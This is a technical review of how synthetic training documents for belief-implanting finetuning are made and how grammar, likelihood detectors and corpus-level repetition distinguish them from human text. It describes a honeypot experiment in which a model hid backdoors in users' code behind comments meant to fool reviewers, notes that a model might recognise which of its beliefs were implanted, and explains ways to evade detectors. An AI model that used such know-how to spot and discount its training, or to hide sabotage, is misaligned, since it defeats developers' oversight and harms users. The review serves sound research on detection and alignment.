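# Statistical signatures that distinguish synthetic training documents from organic text

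## How synthetic training documents are made

Synthetic training documents are texts that a language model writes for use in training a model. Developers produce them by the tens of thousands, sometimes to teach a model true things about itself and sometimes to make it accept a chosen false claim. Organic text is text that people wrote for their own purposes, such as news reports, forum posts, manuals and recipes. The two kinds can differ in style, in how often the same patterns recur across a collection, and in whether the people and studies mentioned in a collection appear anywhere outside it. A statistical signature is a measurable property whose distribution differs between the two. A model that picked up such signatures might learn less from synthetic documents, or might later work out which of its beliefs came from them.

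A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave each actual next token. A token adds almost nothing to the loss when p is close to 1 and a large amount when p is close to 0. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a developer runs this procedure over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Finetuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set, often example conversations that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The loss doesn't measure whether the text is true. A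 model learns that water boils at 100°C because that helps it predict text about water, and enough text with a different number would shift its predictions toward that number.

In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), developers generate many documents that all assume a chosen claim, then train a model on them as if they were more pretraining text. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, April 2025), written mostly at Anthropic, set out the method, and *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, October 2025) refined it. Both papers test it with the false claim that bakers put frozen butter in cake batter and set the oven to 450°F, when the normal setting is 350°F. Both class this claim as egregiously false, which makes it harder to implant than, say, a made-up political event that the model has never read about.

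### From one description to 40,000 documents

The pipeline starts with a universe description (the papers call it a "universe context"), which is several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true. A single sentence would leave too much unspecified because, as Slocum and colleagues point out, a false claim has consequences. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, the year might have a different length. The description specifies such consequences in advance and gives background and reasons that make the claim easier to believe. Wang and colleagues write descriptions in pairs, one for the false world and one for the real one, and build their tests of belief from the pair.

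A language model, the generator, then breaks the universe description into key facts, which for the cake claim would include the oven temperature and the frozen butter. For each fact, the generator lists types of document that might naturally mention it, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. It then expands each type into specific ideas, such as a textbook chapter for catering students on how oven heat affects crust, and writes several full documents for each idea. The generator's prompt includes the whole universe description at every stage so that documents about different facts agree with each other.

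Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of this branching by holding the collection at 40,000 documents and varying the number of distinct prompts used to generate it, down to a single prompt that asked only for paraphrases of the universe description. Models trained on the paraphrases did about as well on direct questions about the claim as models trained on the varied documents. The varied documents worked better for tasks where the claim mattered only indirectly, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

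Next, a model critiques each document and rewrites it once. The obvious targets are placeholders where names should be and passages that reveal the true fact. Wang and colleagues at first reported that this step greatly strengthened the implanted belief. In June 2025 they added a correction explaining that a bug had kept the universe description out of the prompt for the first drafts, so the revision had been repairing unusually bad documents. With the bug fixed, the benefit was more modest. Slocum and colleagues found that one round helped and that a second left belief the same or slightly weaker. Revision was partly meant to make the documents more realistic, but when Wang and colleagues had models rate the documents before and after, the models rated the revised ones as more consistent with the universe description and less realistic.

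Before training, Slocum and colleagues mix the synthetic documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages from C4, a public collection of web text, and put the same short tag at the top of every synthetic document. Both measures are meant to control salience, which is how readily the trained model brings up the claim unprompted. If every training text is about cakes, a general tendency to write about cakes lowers the loss on all of them, and the model then shows that tendency in unrelated conversations. Adding web pages about other things counters this because the same tendency raises the loss on those pages. The tag gives the model a cue that it can associate with the subject. The tag's own tokens are left out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to produce the tag, but it still sees the tag when predicting the text that follows.

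The training methods are standard. In most experiments, Slocum and colleagues start from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta already trained as an assistant. They train on plain documents, with no chat format, using the pretraining loss and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Wang and colleagues mostly train Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a single pass over the documents.

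The October 2025 work used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, some 20 million tokens in total, plus 40,000 web pages. Generating the documents for one claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku cost about $80. Fewer documents are often enough. Slocum and colleagues saw belief emerge between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, though the most implausible claims continued to gain from more. They measure success by the share of test answers in which the model treats the claim as true, which may be called the belief rate. In one test, the model writes code for a smart oven, and a judge model checks which temperature the program assumes. A claim that the model asserts and acts on because of this training is an implanted belief, and many such beliefs survive a good deal of questioning.

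Later teams have kept the same general process but changed its details. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, took 11 key facts from one universe description and had GPT-4.1 produce 75 document types per fact, 40 ideas per type and up to 10 documents per idea. This produced 164,470 documents and roughly 90 million tokens. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) splits the work among three Claude models, with the largest helping with the universe description and the smallest writing the documents. Its larger collection has about 56,000 documents and 200 million tokens, or more than 3,000 tokens per document. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) replaces the later branching steps with a grid that crosses 18 document types with six registers, from encyclopedic to casual, three target lengths and four stances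 towards the fact, from stating it outright to mentioning it in passing. The grid has 1,296 combinations, more than twice the target of 500 documents per fact.

### What the documents are for

The oldest use of synthetic documents is to make test models, called model organisms, which have a known peculiarity that others can practise finding or studying. Wang's group took most of its pipeline from two earlier studies of this kind. In one, researchers used synthetic documents and reinforcement learning to give a model hidden quirks, then asked teams of auditors to discover what was wrong with it. Donnelly and colleagues' test model puts a section sign in its answer when it takes a prompt to be a test, a habit it learned from documents about a fictional company whose models do the same.

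A second use is unlearning, the attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Wang and colleagues trained a model on false instructions for making certain weapons and drugs. When a long adversarial prompt then got past its refusals, the model almost always gave the false instructions. They also tried a honeypot, a false belief that leads a badly behaved model to expose itself. They implanted the claim that human reviewers skip any code under a comment telling them to ignore it, then told the model to hide backdoors in users' code. The model sometimes wrote such comments, which someone could then search for. Putting the same claim in the prompt also worked, so SDF wasn't necessary in this case.

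These uses depend on the model being unable to identify the source of the documents. An auditing exercise serves no purpose if the model can report what its developers recently trained it on, and a honeypot fails if the model recognises it as a test.

Since 2026 developers have also used synthetic documents to teach models about the values they are supposed to have. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) add a stage between pretraining and the finetuning that shapes behaviour. In this stage the model trains on documents that discuss its Model Spec, the developer's written account of how it should act. Two models given identical finetuning afterwards could generalise to different values, depending on which spec their documents had discussed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude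 helped to reduce misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote Reddit threads, emails and research papers describing a world in which Gemini has certain good traits, and trained Gemini 3 Flash on them. Results vary, and OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports that 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well led to much the same conduct in realistic tests as 230,000 about AIs behaving badly. Such documents need not contain false claims, but developers make them in much the same way as documents that do.

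### Where signatures could come in

The same model may write as a food journalist, a chemistry lecturer and an irritable forum user, all recommending the 450°F oven. Its habits of phrasing and structure will then appear across documents that should have nothing in common. Using several models does little to prevent this if, as in *Shallow Beliefs*, only one of them writes the final text.

The universe description also limits variety, because it fixes the names, figures and explanations that thousands of documents inherit. One description in Slocum and colleagues, for a false claim about stock traders, includes a Dr. Elena Marconi, a discovery in 2018 and an analysis of 14 million trades. Organic writing on any subject contains disagreements, mistakes and misremembered figures. The pipeline is designed to keep these out. When Slocum and colleagues revised poor documents in various ways, making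 them more consistent with the description and more direct in stating its content raised belief a lot, while making them more realistic did much less. Developers therefore have an incentive to keep this consistency, even though it helps distinguish the documents from organic text. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), related projects also commonly start from a single description or spec and try to keep the content consistent across the whole collection.

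A tree of prompts also produces groups of closely related documents. The figures in Donnelly and colleagues allow for 33,000 document ideas, so on average about five documents share the same fact, type and idea. Organic collections have no obvious counterpart to such regular groups. A grid of prompts can leave a pattern too. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* asks for documents of 110, 280 or 520 words, so a histogram of their lengths should show three peaks unless the generator is careless about length. That pipeline ends with a mechanical check that drops documents containing strings, such as leftover metadata, that would reveal the collection as synthetic. A check like this examines one document at a time, so it cannot detect peaks in the length distribution or groups of related documents.

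Some of the marks are deliberate. Slocum and colleagues add a tag to every synthetic document and to none of the web pages mixed in with them, so the tag perfectly distinguishes the two.

### Three questions to keep apart

Even if synthetic documents look artificial, separate evidence is needed to show that a model will recognize them as artificial, and further evidence to show that it will therefore not believe them.

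Counting can show whether synthetic and real documents differ, without using a trained model. For instance, when Wang and colleagues collected real news documents to compare with synthetic ones, the real ones were on average twice as long.

One way to test whether a model can recognize synthetic text is to show it some documents and ask. Slocum and colleagues did this with the original Llama model, before any SDF. For most of the claims they studied, it rated the documents as highly synthetic. A model that reads one document at a time may still miss patterns that appear only across thousands of documents.

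The most important question for SDF, and the hardest to test, is whether a model uses the difference between synthetic and organic text, either while it learns or when it later reflects on what it believes. The same Llama model that rated the documents as synthetic still adopted the beliefs in them when trained on them. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model may not consider realism at all during training, or may detect the artificiality but give it little weight. Their result does not show which explanation is right, and signatures can still affect what a model learns. When the synthetic documents carried the tag, the trained model was less inclined to bring up the implanted claim about hot ovens in unrelated conversations, but its belief in the claim weakened little.

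## Marks of machine writing within a single document

A language model draws each token at random from its predictions, so likely tokens come up more often than unlikely ones. A person chooses words for reasons that the preceding text doesn't contain. A food writer might avoid "delicious" because she used it three times in her last column, or mention a leaking freezer because hers leaked that morning. A model predicting her column would give both choices a low probability. Organic text therefore tends to contain more improbable tokens than generated text, and many detectors of machine writing rely on this difference.

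Sampling accounts for only part of the difference. Post-training, the finetuning that turns a model into an assistant, pushes it towards polished, well-organised answers, a much narrower range of writing than the web. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They had pairs of models, each made up of a base model with pretraining only and the assistant built from it, continue the openings of scientific abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. All continuations stayed within 20% of the length of the human original. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations as machine-written but only 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero, a rival product, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%.

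Those detectors presumably learned from assistants' writing, so they might be bad at spotting base models, but a measure that involves no detector gave the same order. Anand and colleagues compared each continuation with an index of text from before 2023 and measured the length of the word-for-word matches. In all five kinds of writing, human continuations had the longest matches on average, followed by base models' and then assistants'. The generators used for SDF, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1, are post-trained assistants, so their documents should carry stronger marks than base models' would.

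### Grammar and vocabulary

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, compared the grammar of human and machine writing. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic articles. Six models (two versions of GPT-4o and four of Llama 3) were given the first passage and wrote 500 more words in the same style. The team then counted 66 features in the models' text and in the real second passage, using a set that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to describe how kinds of English differ.

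GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "the baker, wiping her hands, opened the oven", at 5.3 times the human rate. It used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 2.1 times the human rate, and the passive voice without an agent about half as often as people did. This makes its prose dense and noun-heavy in genres where people write quite differently. The base versions of Llama stayed close to human rates. Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones.

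Using only the 66 counts, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) identified which of seven sources produced a passage 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its errors confused two sizes of the same model. It misclassified 4.2% of machine passages as human and 9.8% of human passages as machine-written. When the task was to distinguish a single model from human writers, accuracy was typically 93–98%, even on a second collection of texts. Accuracy dropped sharply on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, where classifiers trained on base-model output did no better than chance. A classifier trained on one genre and one model may therefore not work on another.

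Comparisons like these need to account for how much human passages differ from each other. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) does so by dividing the gap between model and human text by the standard error of the differences between two consecutive human passages. Some gaps are small. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) used linguistic features to separate scientific texts from versions that models had modified, and reached an AUROC of only 0.65. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

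The words that models overuse change faster than their grammar. In Reinhart's data, GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its passages. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 112 everyday tasks, such as emails and workplace chats, and compared them with human writing from before ChatGPT. The median model no longer overused "delve" or "tapestry", but the models averaged between 1.5 and 16.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, while no human collection exceeded 0.041. The human texts were blog posts, tweets, chat messages and Enron's emails, in which few people would have bothered to type an em dash, so a comparison with published books would probably show a smaller gap.

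Vocabulary size is harder to interpret because longer texts repeat more words, whoever writes them. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports a type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) of 0.73 for human peer reviews and 0.57 to 0.70 for those by 12 models, but the models' reviews were mostly two to three times as long. Roongta and colleagues used MTLD, a measure designed to depend less on length, and found that all 18 models had a more varied vocabulary than people in all four kinds of writing.

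Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, found a similar pattern in text mostly from an older model, Bloomz. GPT-2 predicted the machine text better than the human text, but a standard compression program shrank the machine text less. They suggest that models use likely words at each step but a wider vocabulary overall. If so, text can be predictable to a language model without being repetitive.

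### Layout and the habits of particular models

The marks also differ enough between models for a classifier to identify which one wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected answers to the same prompts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They finetuned an existing text model on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on 1,000 more. They then removed or altered parts of the text and retrained the classifier to find out what in the text distinguished the models.

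| What the classifier received | Accuracy (chance is 20%) |
|---|---|
| The full answer | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Layout only, with the words masked | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Classifiers can identify a model largely from its word choice, since scrambling the word order lowers accuracy only slightly. Many of the telling words are transitions and openers, such as "certainly" and "overall" for GPT-4o and "according to the text" for Claude. But translating the answers into Chinese removes every English word and hardly lowers accuracy, so, as Sun and colleagues conclude, the models must also differ in what they say and in how much detail. Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier for each altered version, so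 the 91% figures show that the information survives paraphrase and translation, but not that a detector built for the original answers would still work.

Layout also helps identify the model. Claude often wrote without bold text or headers, while the other models used them more. A news article or forum post gives a generator fewer occasions for such formatting, but the model can still be identified without it. When Sun and colleagues told four open-weight models to write in plain text, classification accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. They also took prompts from Cosmopedia, a dataset made for generating synthetic training text, and a classifier trained on ordinary chat answers named the right model for 98.9% of the responses. Changing how the model samples does little to hide the source either. Classifiers told sampling methods apart with at most 59.6% accuracy, where guessing gives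 50%, so sampling doesn't explain the differences between models.

These habits can pass from one model to another through training data. Sun and colleagues finetuned two different base models on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They also finetuned copies of one base model on answers from two different generators, and a classifier could then distinguish the copies with 98.9% accuracy. SDF may therefore transfer some of the generator's style along with the chosen claim, although it uses pretraining-style documents rather than dialogues.

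Such borrowing may be why some generators are now hard to identify. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 single texts by 34 models, with no examples to learn from. It named the right laboratory for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35% from any of the other eight laboratories. It usually mistook texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude's. Desai and colleagues suggest distillation, training one model on another's output, as a possible cause. Attribution also gets harder when a model has only polished a text. In *Beyond Via* (2026), classifiers correctly identified which of four models had polished a scientific abstract about 60% of the time.

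### Detectors built on likelihood

Some detectors don't look for particular words or constructions at all. They use the probabilities that a language model assigns to the text. The log-perplexity of a text x is the pretraining loss measured on its L tokens:

log PPL(x) = −(1/L) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Perplexity is the exponential of this number. The simplest detector flags any text whose perplexity falls below a threshold.

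Suppose a model is given the words "The cake should" and every word is one token. A generated text continues "cool completely before slicing", and the model gives these words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5. A person writes "sulk in its tin" instead, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. (All the numbers are invented.) The products are 0.08 and 0.0004, with natural logarithms of −2.53 and −7.82. Dividing these by four, the number of words, and changing the sign gives log-perplexities of 0.63 and 1.96, or perplexities of 1.9 and 7.1. The person's phrase has about the same perplexity as if each word had been one of seven equally likely words.

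Low perplexity doesn't prove that a machine wrote a text, because famous human texts that the model has memorised are also easy to predict. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) observed that Llama 3.1 70B's predictions had very low entropy on Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, meaning that they were concentrated on a few tokens.

DetectGPT, from Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compares a text with slightly altered copies of itself:

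d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃) over altered copies x̃

The detector blanks out random two-word spans until about 15% of the words are gone and has another model, T5, fill the gaps. It does this up to 100 times, then computes each copy's probability under the model suspected of writing the original. Generated text tends to lie near a local peak of probability, so almost any change makes it less likely, whereas changes to human text may make it more or less likely. The score d(x) estimates how sharply the log-probability curves downwards around the text. It approximates half the negative trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

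In the cake example, suppose three altered copies of the generated phrase have log-probabilities of −3.4, −4.1 and −3.9. Their mean is −3.8, so d is 1.27. If copies of the human phrase score −7.1, −8.6 and −7.9, their mean is −7.87 and d is only 0.04. DetectGPT then divides d by the standard deviation of the copies' scores, which gives 3.5 for the generated phrase and 0.06 for the human one. On fake news articles by GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, this method reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of its kind. But it needs the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, and scoring 100 copies is slow. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) avoids most of that work by comparing each token with the alternatives at the same position.

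Prompts cause a different problem. Someone who asks a model for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist will get text that looks surprising to any detector that hasn't seen the request. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, deal with this by dividing the surprise of the text by the surprise one would expect from a machine at the same points. Their score uses two closely related models, M₁ and M₂:

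B(x) = log PPL of x under M₁ / log X-PPL of x under M₁ and M₂

log X-PPL(x) = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ M₁(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) · log M₂(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This second quantity, the log of the cross-perplexity, is the average negative log probability that M₂ assigns to tokens drawn from M₁'s predictions.

Suppose there are three possible tokens at one position. M₁ gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and M₂ gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The denominator is −(0.5 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 1.05. A writer who picks the first token scores 0.69/1.05 = 0.66, and one who picks the third scores 1.61/1.05 = 1.53. If both models instead spread their predictions evenly over ten tokens, any choice has a surprise of 2.30. That is more than the surprise of the unlikely token in the first case, but the denominator is also 2.30, so the ratio is 1. The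 capybara text scored 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901 under which text is classified as machine-written, although its perplexity was above the average for human writing. Hans and colleagues reported that their detector caught over 90% of ChatGPT's text at a false-positive rate (the share of human texts wrongly flagged) of 0.01%.

### How detectors do on recent models

Later tests of likelihood-based detectors have given mixed results. In *DetectZoo* (2026), Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC for stories by GPT-4o was 0.83 in one experiment and 0.99 in another, so its performance evidently depends heavily on details of the set-up. Anand and colleagues found Fast-DetectGPT unreliable, with too many false positives on human text. In Creanga and Dinu's test, Binoculars had an AUROC of only 0.217. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the detector usually scored human texts as more machine-like than synthetic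 ones. Reversing the scores would give 0.783, so the two kinds of text did differ, but in the opposite direction to the one the method assumes.

Classifiers trained on large numbers of human and machine texts now do much better. On the texts that Desai and colleagues gathered from 24 public datasets, Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the entirely machine-written ones and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. (The best general-purpose models now do about as well with only a prompt.) One of the paper's authors works for Pangram's maker, but others have found similarly low false-positive rates. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no false positives from Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts, and both caught every text the team generated with recent models. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports one false positive from Pangram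 among 5,000 human abstracts.

The same study found far more misses when a model had rewritten a person's abstract. Pangram called 26.5% of such abstracts in the social sciences fully human, and 45.2% in the health sciences. The rate depended strongly on the model version. Part of the difficulty with mixed authorship is defining it. Desai and colleagues point to one dataset whose lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words, and a detector that calls such a text human is hardly wrong. The choice of labels also affects false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts were also counted as AI.

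Detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero classified 108 of 500 news articles as human-written, though an earlier version of Pangram had labelled all 500 AI-generated.

Synthetic training documents are easier to detect than partly generated text because they are generated from start to finish. If Pangram were as accurate on the mixture that Slocum's group trained on as it was on the public datasets, filtering with it would remove about 38,800 of the 40,000 synthetic documents and hardly any of the web pages.

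### Rewriting to look human

In 2023, paraphrasing machine-generated text was enough to defeat many detectors. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used a second model to paraphrase generated passages of about 300 tokens, sometimes several times. DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.252. At a 1% false-positive rate, a trained detector from OpenAI caught every machine passage before paraphrasing and 60% afterward. The study used early detectors and small generators such as GPT-2 and OPT.

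Creanga and Dinu got a very different result with a classifier based on RoBERTa, an older language model. They asked Mistral-7B to rewrite machine text to sound more human and less robotic, over three successive rounds, and the classifier still flagged 95% of the texts. The rewriting also moved the texts further from human writing in verb diversity, the number of distinct verbs divided by the total. It rose from 0.766 to 0.924, while the human average was 0.572.

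Length probably explains some of the rise in verb diversity. The rewritten texts had 18 verbs on average, against 50 in the machine originals and 62 in the human texts, and a text with so few verbs has little opportunity to repeat one. Length can't be the whole explanation, though. When Creanga and Dinu had Mistral write for different readers, the texts in a PhD style were longer than those for a five-year-old, yet their verbs were more varied. The 95% figure also needs some caution, because the same classifier flagged 76.3% of human scientific abstracts and will go on flagging formal prose after a rewrite.

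The few texts that escaped the classifier were plain and repetitive. One, which scored zero, explained the food chain to a child in sentences that all followed the same pattern. Translating texts from English to French to German and back to English let only 2% escape. A search for single-word substitutions that would lower the score failed for 49 texts out of 50, which suggests that the signal was spread across the text. The most effective trick, replacing letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, worked on 41% of texts until the researchers converted the letters back before running the classifier.

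Edits to human writing provide evidence that doesn't depend on a detector. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares how people and models revise essays. People changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5% in most cases. Models asked for minimal edits still used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns. Asking an assistant to make a synthetic document more natural may therefore add the marks it was meant to remove. This would fit the lower realism ratings Wang's group saw after revision.

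Changing the generator may reduce detection more than asking it to rewrite. Anand and colleagues removed a single direction from the internal activations of 11 assistants while they wrote, and Pangram's detection rate dropped by more than 70 percentage points for eight of them.

### A ceiling for any detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every possible detector. It depends on the total variation distance, TV, between human and machine text. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines this as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event. An event here is any set of texts, such as all those that contain the word "tapestry". If a machine text falls in some set 30% of the time and a human text 20% of the time, and no other set shows a larger gap, then TV is 0.1. Identical sources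 have a TV of 0, and sources that never produce the same text have a TV of 1. The theorem states that for any detector

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The texts a detector flags at a given threshold form a set, so the share of machine texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the first share against the second. Guessing produces the diagonal, with an area of 1/2. A curve TV above the diagonal would add a band of area TV, but no detector can catch more than 100% of machine texts, so the part of the band above 100%, a triangle of area TV²/2, must be subtracted. At TV = 0.1, the maximum AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, hardly better than guessing. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least about 0.55, and catching 90% of machine texts with 1% false positives requires a TV of at least 0.89.

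The theorem doesn't determine how large TV is for real models. Sadasivan and colleagues expected it to shrink as models improved. In their experiments with small networks on artificial data and with four sizes of GPT-2, the estimated distance fell as the models grew. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that improvement would have this effect, because DetectGPT still worked well on the largest models they could test and because developers had begun to train models for goals other than imitating text. Later evidence supports them. Any detector's success puts a lower limit on TV, and one that catches 97% of machine texts with almost no false positives implies a TV of at least about 0.97 for the texts in that test. Base models may well come close to human text as they improve, but the assistants that write the synthetic documents have had further training that moves them away from it.

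Even if the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text became small for single documents, a detector could still examine many documents at once. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the TV between sets of independent samples from the two sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sets grow.

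## Repetition across a corpus, and what many documents reveal together

A collection of documents can be identifiable as synthetic even when no single document is. Suppose every organic article on some subject quotes an expert with one of 100 equally common names, while a generator picks one of those names at random and uses it in every article. One article cannot distinguish the two sources, because each name is equally likely from either. But two articles from the generator always share a name, while two organic articles do so only 1% of the time, so the total variation distance (TV) between the sources rises from 0 for one article to 0.99 for a pair.

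Real generators can behave a little like this. One team that relies heavily on SDF found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in its synthetic documents. That count covers all the team's data, so it isn't a rate per document, but the team's usual training run has only about 9,600 documents. The name is ordinary, so an editor checking the documents one by one would have had little reason to object to it.

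### Measures of repetition

The number of distinct words in a collection grows as the collection gets longer, but more and more slowly, because most of the words in each new document have appeared before. Heaps' law describes this growth as

V(n) = K · n^β

where V(n) is the number of distinct words among the first n, and K and β are constants that researchers fit to the collection. The exponent β determines how fast new words keep arriving. If β is 0.6, doubling the amount of text multiplies the vocabulary by 1.52. If β is 0.5, doubling multiplies it by only 1.41.

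Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fitted the law to people's answers to a set of about 15,000 questions and to answers by 12 models. For the human answers, K was 12.5 and β was 0.618. The models had higher values of K, from 16.4 to 28.3, and lower values of β, from 0.531 to 0.576. Their curves therefore start higher but rise more slowly. Putting the constants for people and for GPT-4o into the formula gives these vocabularies:

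| Words of text | Distinct words, people | Distinct words, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,370 | 1,440 |
| 10,000 | 3,700 | 3,530 |
| 1,000,000 | 63,700 | 45,800 |

According to the fitted curves, human text has more distinct words than text from any of the 12 models by a length of about 12,000 words. The curves put the models ahead in short texts, but this is less certain because the formula fits short texts badly. For the largest Llama model, it predicts more distinct words than total words in any text shorter than about 1,240 words.

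Answer length also explains some of the later deficit. The models' answers averaged 243 tokens and the human ones 79, so a million tokens cover about 12,700 human answers but only 4,100 from a model. Fewer answers cover fewer subjects and so introduce fewer new words. The human answers also came from many writers, while each model is in effect a single writer.

*Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite mediocre web pages into better training text, then counted the distinct bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring words. The phrase "the cake sank and the cake burned" has six bigrams, of which five are distinct, because "the cake" occurs twice. To control for length, the paper compared samples with equal numbers of tokens as well as samples with equal numbers of documents. Ordinary web pages had the most distinct bigrams in both comparisons, so length alone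 doesn't explain their lead. With equal numbers of tokens, the rewritten pages came a close second, ahead of three other kinds of synthetic text. The gap was small, probably because every rewrite started from a different web page, whereas an SDF pipeline starts every document from the same universe description.

Counts of exact phrases miss patterns that repeat with different words. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) looks for grammatical templates instead. A program labels every word with its part of speech and finds sequences of four to eight labels that recur across the collection.

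Grouping phrases by grammatical template can reveal repetition that counts of individual phrases understate. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) lists the most common four-word phrases in a dataset of 2 million simple English stories generated with GPT-4o mini. "Felt a spark of" appeared in 3.7% of stories, "felt a rush of" in 3.5%, "felt the weight of" in 3.1% and "felt a sense of" in 2.3%. All four phrases follow the same template of a past-tense verb, an article, a noun and a preposition. Together they could account for up to about 12.5% of stories, compared with 7.5% for the most common single phrase, "took a deep breath".

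Finke and colleagues searched for templates of six labels and found that 88.9% of the stories contained at least one of the 100 most frequent. They had no human stories for comparison, though, and people also write phrases that follow very common patterns, such as "in the corner of the room". Without a human baseline, a high template rate can show that one synthetic collection is more repetitive than another, but not that a collection is synthetic.

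Openings are another place to look. For *SlopBench*, the test of 18 models on everyday writing tasks, Roongta and colleagues had each model attempt every task up to ten times, which produced 19,928 texts. They recorded the first five words of each attempt and found the share p of attempts that used the commonest opening. Since even ten different openings give a p of 1/10, they subtracted this minimum and rescaled the result:

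opening score = 100 × (average p − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

where N is the number of attempts. The score is 0 when all the openings differ and 100 when they are all the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest score, 24.8, and Mistral Large the highest, 91.2. In other words, about three in ten of DeepSeek's attempts at a typical task began with the same five words, and about nine in ten of Mistral's did. Many of the repeated openings were greetings to the person named in the task, which anyone would repeat. But removing greetings and headings lowered Mistral's score only to 90.0.

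Roongta and colleagues didn't ask people to write the same email ten times, and people might well repeat themselves if asked. But organic collections seldom contain ten attempts by one writer at the same request, while an SDF pipeline routinely produces them.

The last measure compares meanings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine distance is 1 minus that similarity. The distance is 0 for lists that point in the same direction and 1 for unrelated ones. Among 5,000 sentences, Schaffelder and Gatt found an average distance of 0.971 for human answers and 0.951 for the models' answers. Both are close to 1 because most of the questions were unrelated. The gap looks larger when expressed as similarity, which averaged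 0.029 for people and 0.049 for models.

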